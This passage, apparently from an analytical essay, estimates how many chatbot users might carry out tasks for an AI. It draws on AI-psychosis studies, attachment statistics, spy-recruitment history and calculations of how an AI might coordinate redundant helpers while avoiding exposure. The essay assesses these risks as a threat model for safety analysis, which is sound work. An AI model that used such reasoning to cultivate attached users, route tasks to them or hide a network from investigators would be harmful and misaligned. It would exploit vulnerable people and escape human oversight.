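- In three it was a catalyst, which set off symptoms in somebody who had been healthy.
- In one it was a co-author, which built up a harmful story with the patient.

If the complaint about Gavalas is accurate, Gemini fits the co-author category, the rarest of the four. But the raters worked from doctors' notes, which may not record whether the patient or the chatbot first brought up an idea.

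All but four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's sycophancy. ChatGPT also gained many users in those two years, and doctors had more reason to ask about it. Even after the release, the hospital saw only about one case a month. That may be why John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist who helped devise the four categories, saw so few cases himself. He said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came.

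### Why the rate doesn't apply to all users

Applying 0.013% to 1.2 billion ChatGPT users would give 156,000 people, but that estimate is unreliable. The 215,712 patients were all receiving mental health care, so they were more likely than most people to become psychotic, and nobody knows how many of them used a chatbot. The search also missed people who never sought treatment and cases where the doctor hadn't written anything about AI. Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, so we can't say whether 156,000 is too high or too low.

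OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The first figure is more than five times the Vanderbilt rate, but it includes people whose symptoms had nothing to do with a chatbot. OpenAI also warns that looking for such rare conversations produces false positives.

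Psychosis is a poor measure of willingness to act for an AI. Someone with delusions about a chatbot may be terrified of it, and someone in good mental health may happily do an AI a favour, as Schiavo did when she hosted the reading in the park.

Some people with delusions do become violent. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* reports that a forensic psychiatrist in California evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in one year, and that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes. Both had developed messianic beliefs. Nothing in the account suggests that a chatbot had asked either of them to do anything.

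### From 1.2 billion users to one finished task

Any estimate of how many people would carry out a task for a chatbot has to start with a guess, and one in a million is a convenient one. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, so that rate would give 1,200 people. The number of distinct weekly users may be lower, since Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) notes that someone with several accounts can count more than once.

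If 0.15% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users are unusually attached to it, that is 1.8 million people, and the guess that one in a million users would act implies that one in 1,500 of the attached users would. At its estimated peak, Spiralism involved a much larger share of users than one in a million, but they were mostly asked to post on Reddit.

An AI that wants a specific task done needs someone who lives near enough, has the right skill or access, agrees to do it and finishes it. All the percentages in the table below are invented. Each of the last two columns changes one assumption and shows how many people would then finish the task.

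| Assumption | Middle value | People left | Result with a lower value | Result with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would act for a chatbot at all | 1 in a million | 1,200 | 0.09 (1 in 10 million) | 9 (1 in 100,000) |
| Lives near enough | 10% | 120 | 0.09 (1%) | 4.5 (50%) |
| Has the skill or access | 10% | 12 | 0.09 (1%) | 4.5 (50%) |
| Agrees to this task | 25% | 3 | 0.18 (5%) | 1.8 (50%) |
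| Finishes it | 30% | 0.9 | 0.3 (10%) | 1.8 (60%) |

With the middle values, the expected number of people who would complete the task falls from 1,200 to 0.9. If people act independently, the AI has a 59% chance of finding at least one such person in the world. The expected number is 0.00006 with all the lower values and 900 with all the higher ones. The largest answer is fifteen million times the smallest, so no single figure, including the 1,200, deserves much weight.

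Multiplying the percentages also assumes that they are independent, which is unlikely. People devoted enough to agree are probably more likely to finish, which would help the AI. But if the most devoted people tend to be out of work, few of them will have useful access.

The location assumption matters even for very easy errands. A city with 1.2 million ChatGPT users would have, on average, about one person willing to act for a chatbot, and a 30% chance of having none. If that person were away for the weekend, nobody would collect a parcel from a locker there unpaid, although plenty of couriers could be hired to do it.

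Anyone with a bank account can rent a server from almost anywhere, so the location and skill filters exclude few people for that task. With both filters set to 100%, the middle values give 90 people. A shortage of helpers therefore affects Karnofsky's scenario, in which a few allies rent computers for an AI, much less than a plan that needs a particular person in a particular building.

### Who becomes attached

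Young adults are about twice as likely as American adults overall to say they get emotional support from a chatbot, according to the Pew surveys. That doesn't fit very well with the commenter's impression that the people who declare love for a model are mostly older women, but getting support from a chatbot is different from being in love with it. The Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were younger than the patients in the comparison groups, and about two-thirds of them were men.

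Heavy use seems to be a better sign of attachment than age or sex. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes research in which OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. They also had more emotional conversations, some of which included pet names or discussions of AI consciousness. Talking aloud made no difference to the outcomes, which is some evidence against the idea that voice strengthens the bond.

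Heavy chatbot use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use chatbots more. Either way, someone who spends much of the day talking to a chatbot probably has time to run an errand for one. They may be less likely to have a job with access to a laboratory or a data centre, but this is a guess, and many people with responsible jobs are lonely outside work.

The people most open to a chatbot's ideas may also be poor at carrying out a long task. In the Vanderbilt study, 61% of the patients with AI psychosis were having their first psychotic episode. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people at this stage are "hungry for answers" because what is happening to them is confusing, which might make a chatbot's explanation very persuasive. But psychosis often disrupts sleep, concentration and work, and a patient who responds to treatment may stop believing the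 explanation. Attachment can be unreliable in other ways. By his own account, Chail gave up at Windsor because of something his chatbot had told him two weeks earlier.

Vulnerable people would be hard to identify from their medical histories. Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026) reports that the 28 patients did not differ from the others in hospital stays, psychiatric drugs or suicide attempts.

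East Germany's foreign intelligence service started instead with people who had access. Its head, Markus Wolf, sent male agents, known as Romeos, to seduce women who worked as secretaries, telephonists and filing clerks. According to the NZ Herald, the women were often young, single or unhappily married, underpaid and overqualified, and they could supply a wide range of documents. Wolf chose the men more for affability and emotional intelligence than for looks, because he thought the women wanted intimacy most.

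A junior job can therefore give somebody the access a spy needs, and a chatbot can offer a kind of intimacy. But a companion chatbot doesn't choose who downloads its app. To copy Wolf, it would have to find a lonely clerk in the right office among its users, or approach one who doesn't use the app, without the advantage of months of conversation.

### What motivated spies

Spies are a useful comparison because they do long, secret and illegal work that requires access. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Herbig (2017) studied 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences and assigned each a main motive. The percentages below use her groups, which are based on when each person began offending.

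| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All 209 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% | 49% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 22% | 18% | 35% | 25% |
| Resentment, usually about a job | 17% | 7% | 15% | 13% |
| A wish to please somebody | 7% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The few remaining people acted for thrills or recognition. Money was the most common motive overall, but loyalty had become almost as common by the last period. Herbig thinks loyalty rose partly because more people with access to secrets now have foreign ties, and partly because she included more kinds of offence, such as leaks.

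A wish to please was the main motive for only seven of the 67 people who began after 1990, but it was at least part of the motive for 22. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who spied for China, used friendship, money and deception to get secrets from Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst. Kuo took Bergersen to restaurants and to Las Vegas, paid for his gambling there, and let him hope for a consulting job. He also told Bergersen, falsely, that the secrets were going to Taiwan.

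Few of these spies were like the unpaid believers who would be most useful to an AI. Of the 94 who received no money, about half were caught before they could pass anything on, and only 24 worked for nothing because of ideology or loyalty.

According to Gedenkbibliothek's *Deutschland, einig Spitzel-Land* (2011), a report of a talk by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, 60% of East Germany's spies in the West were motivated by ideology, 7% by personal affection and under 1% by blackmail. Few spied to top up their salaries. East Germany shared a language with the people it was recruiting and could appeal to those who already sympathised with socialism. East Germany's spy service shredded most of its files in 1989 and 1990, so these percentages depend on trials, defectors and the databases that survived.

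Personal ties came well behind the leading motive in both countries, and the true share for romance must be lower still, since the German 7% includes old friends. But the recruiters' limits may explain this as much as anything about the recruits, since a Romeo could court only a few women at a time and might need months to do it. A chatbot can court many people at once, so people motivated by attachment could make up a larger share of an AI's helpers than of any human spy service's.

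Some spies lasted a long time, whether they worked for money or out of belief. John Walker, a US Navy radioman, sold secrets to the Soviet Union for almost two decades. Ana Montes, an American defence analyst, spied for Cuba for about 16 years because she objected to US policy in Latin America. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, wrote 30 reports for Kuo over eleven years, at $800 to $1,500 each. These careers are famous or well documented, though, and anyone who quit unnoticed after a month would not appear in the records.

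Herbig found that surveillance and tips accounted for about three-fifths of the publicly known ways investigators detected spies. Confessions made up about 9%. Financial analysis was one of many methods in a miscellaneous category that made up 17%, and investigators used it on people they already suspected. So payment records may be less important in finding spies than the cost argument suggests, although the authorities often keep their methods secret. Her detection figures don't separate paid spies from unpaid ones, so they don't show which kind stays hidden longer.

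German courts sent only 61 of about 1,500 western agents to prison. This is weak evidence that ideological spies are good at hiding, since many files no longer existed, the time limit for prosecution was short, and judges were lenient because the country the spies had served was gone.

### Why a thousand devotees are not an organisation

Spies also need a lot of support. The East German foreign intelligence service had 4,600 full-time staff, and Müller-Enbergs estimates that about 10,000 officials in all worked on West Germany. East Germany had just over 1,900 agents and contacts there, some of whom didn't know whom they were helping. That is between two and five officials for each agent or contact, though many of the officials were probably analysing information or doing other work.

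Some of the work was fiddly. The service gave its couriers forged passports with the details of real West Germans, so somebody had to check that those people weren't in prison or involved in lawsuits. Contact with a handler could also be dangerous. One valuable agent, code-named Fichtel, came under suspicion after his handler stayed in his flat, and he had to persuade investigators that the man was just a tourist.

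An AI would need to give its helpers the same sort of attention if its plan had several steps that depended on one another. Suppose there are five steps, each done by a different person with a 30% chance of finishing, as in the cost example. The chance that all five finish is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If the AI instead gives each step to nine people, there is a 96% chance that at least one of them finishes it. That takes 45 people, and the whole plan still works only 81% of the time. With hired people who finish 80% of the time, two per step give the same odds, so the plan needs only ten people.

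The extra people make mistakes and discovery more likely. Two of them might turn up at the same locker and start talking. The AI would also have to ask many more than 45 people, since most would refuse. Some tasks, such as a break-in, don't allow a second attempt because a failure puts people on guard.

Discovering one member of a group can quickly expose the others, as happened with Kuo's network. The FBI found Kuo's name in the address book of another man it was investigating for spying for China. Agents followed Kuo, which led them to Bergersen and to Kuo's courier, who was also his lover. They arrested Kuo at Fondren's house, so they investigated Fondren too. Kuo then cooperated with Fondren's prosecution.

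An AI would also need to replace helpers who leave, as many spiralists did. A courier company can advertise for another courier, but a new helper of this kind has to become attached to the AI first.

### Holding many conversations at once

The obvious reply is that an AI can talk to thousands of people at the same time, remember what each has promised, and answer at any hour when one of them panics. If a human service needs several officials for each agent because officials get tired and can be in only one place, software might do the same work with none. The helpers would also never have to meet, so a network like Kuo's would be harder to expose.

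There is good evidence for part of the claim that persuaded people would be reliable and numerous enough. Commercial chatbots already talk to huge numbers of people at once, and Gressel and colleagues found that an AI agent kept up a week of friendly texting better than human partners did. Ride-hailing and delivery apps direct large numbers of workers who never meet. But those workers are paid for standard tasks, and the companies that run the apps handle complaints, accidents and disputes.

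There is much less evidence that an AI can coordinate unpaid people. Most of the people at the AI Village reading only had to turn up and listen, and there is little sign that anyone carried out the recruitment plan in the spiralists' encoded messages. No AI is known to have secretly guided several volunteers through steps that depended on each other.

Ordinary chatbots also lack a way to coordinate their helpers, because companies normally keep each user's conversations separate. A chatbot that asks one user to collect a parcel can't tell another user's chatbot that the parcel is on its way. Spiralists had to copy and paste messages between their chatbots. An AI could coordinate its helpers if it ran its own service or got access to everyone's conversations, but it would then be far more capable than the chatbots people have become attached to so far.

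If every helper knows only the AI, the whole operation depends on that one system, a weakness that human networks can avoid. Investigators who seize the system may get every conversation, and a company that changes it can weaken every relationship at once. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that a single update had cut undesirable replies to emotionally dependent users by about 80%. If the AI went offline for good, its helpers wouldn't know whom to contact, or even that other helpers existed.
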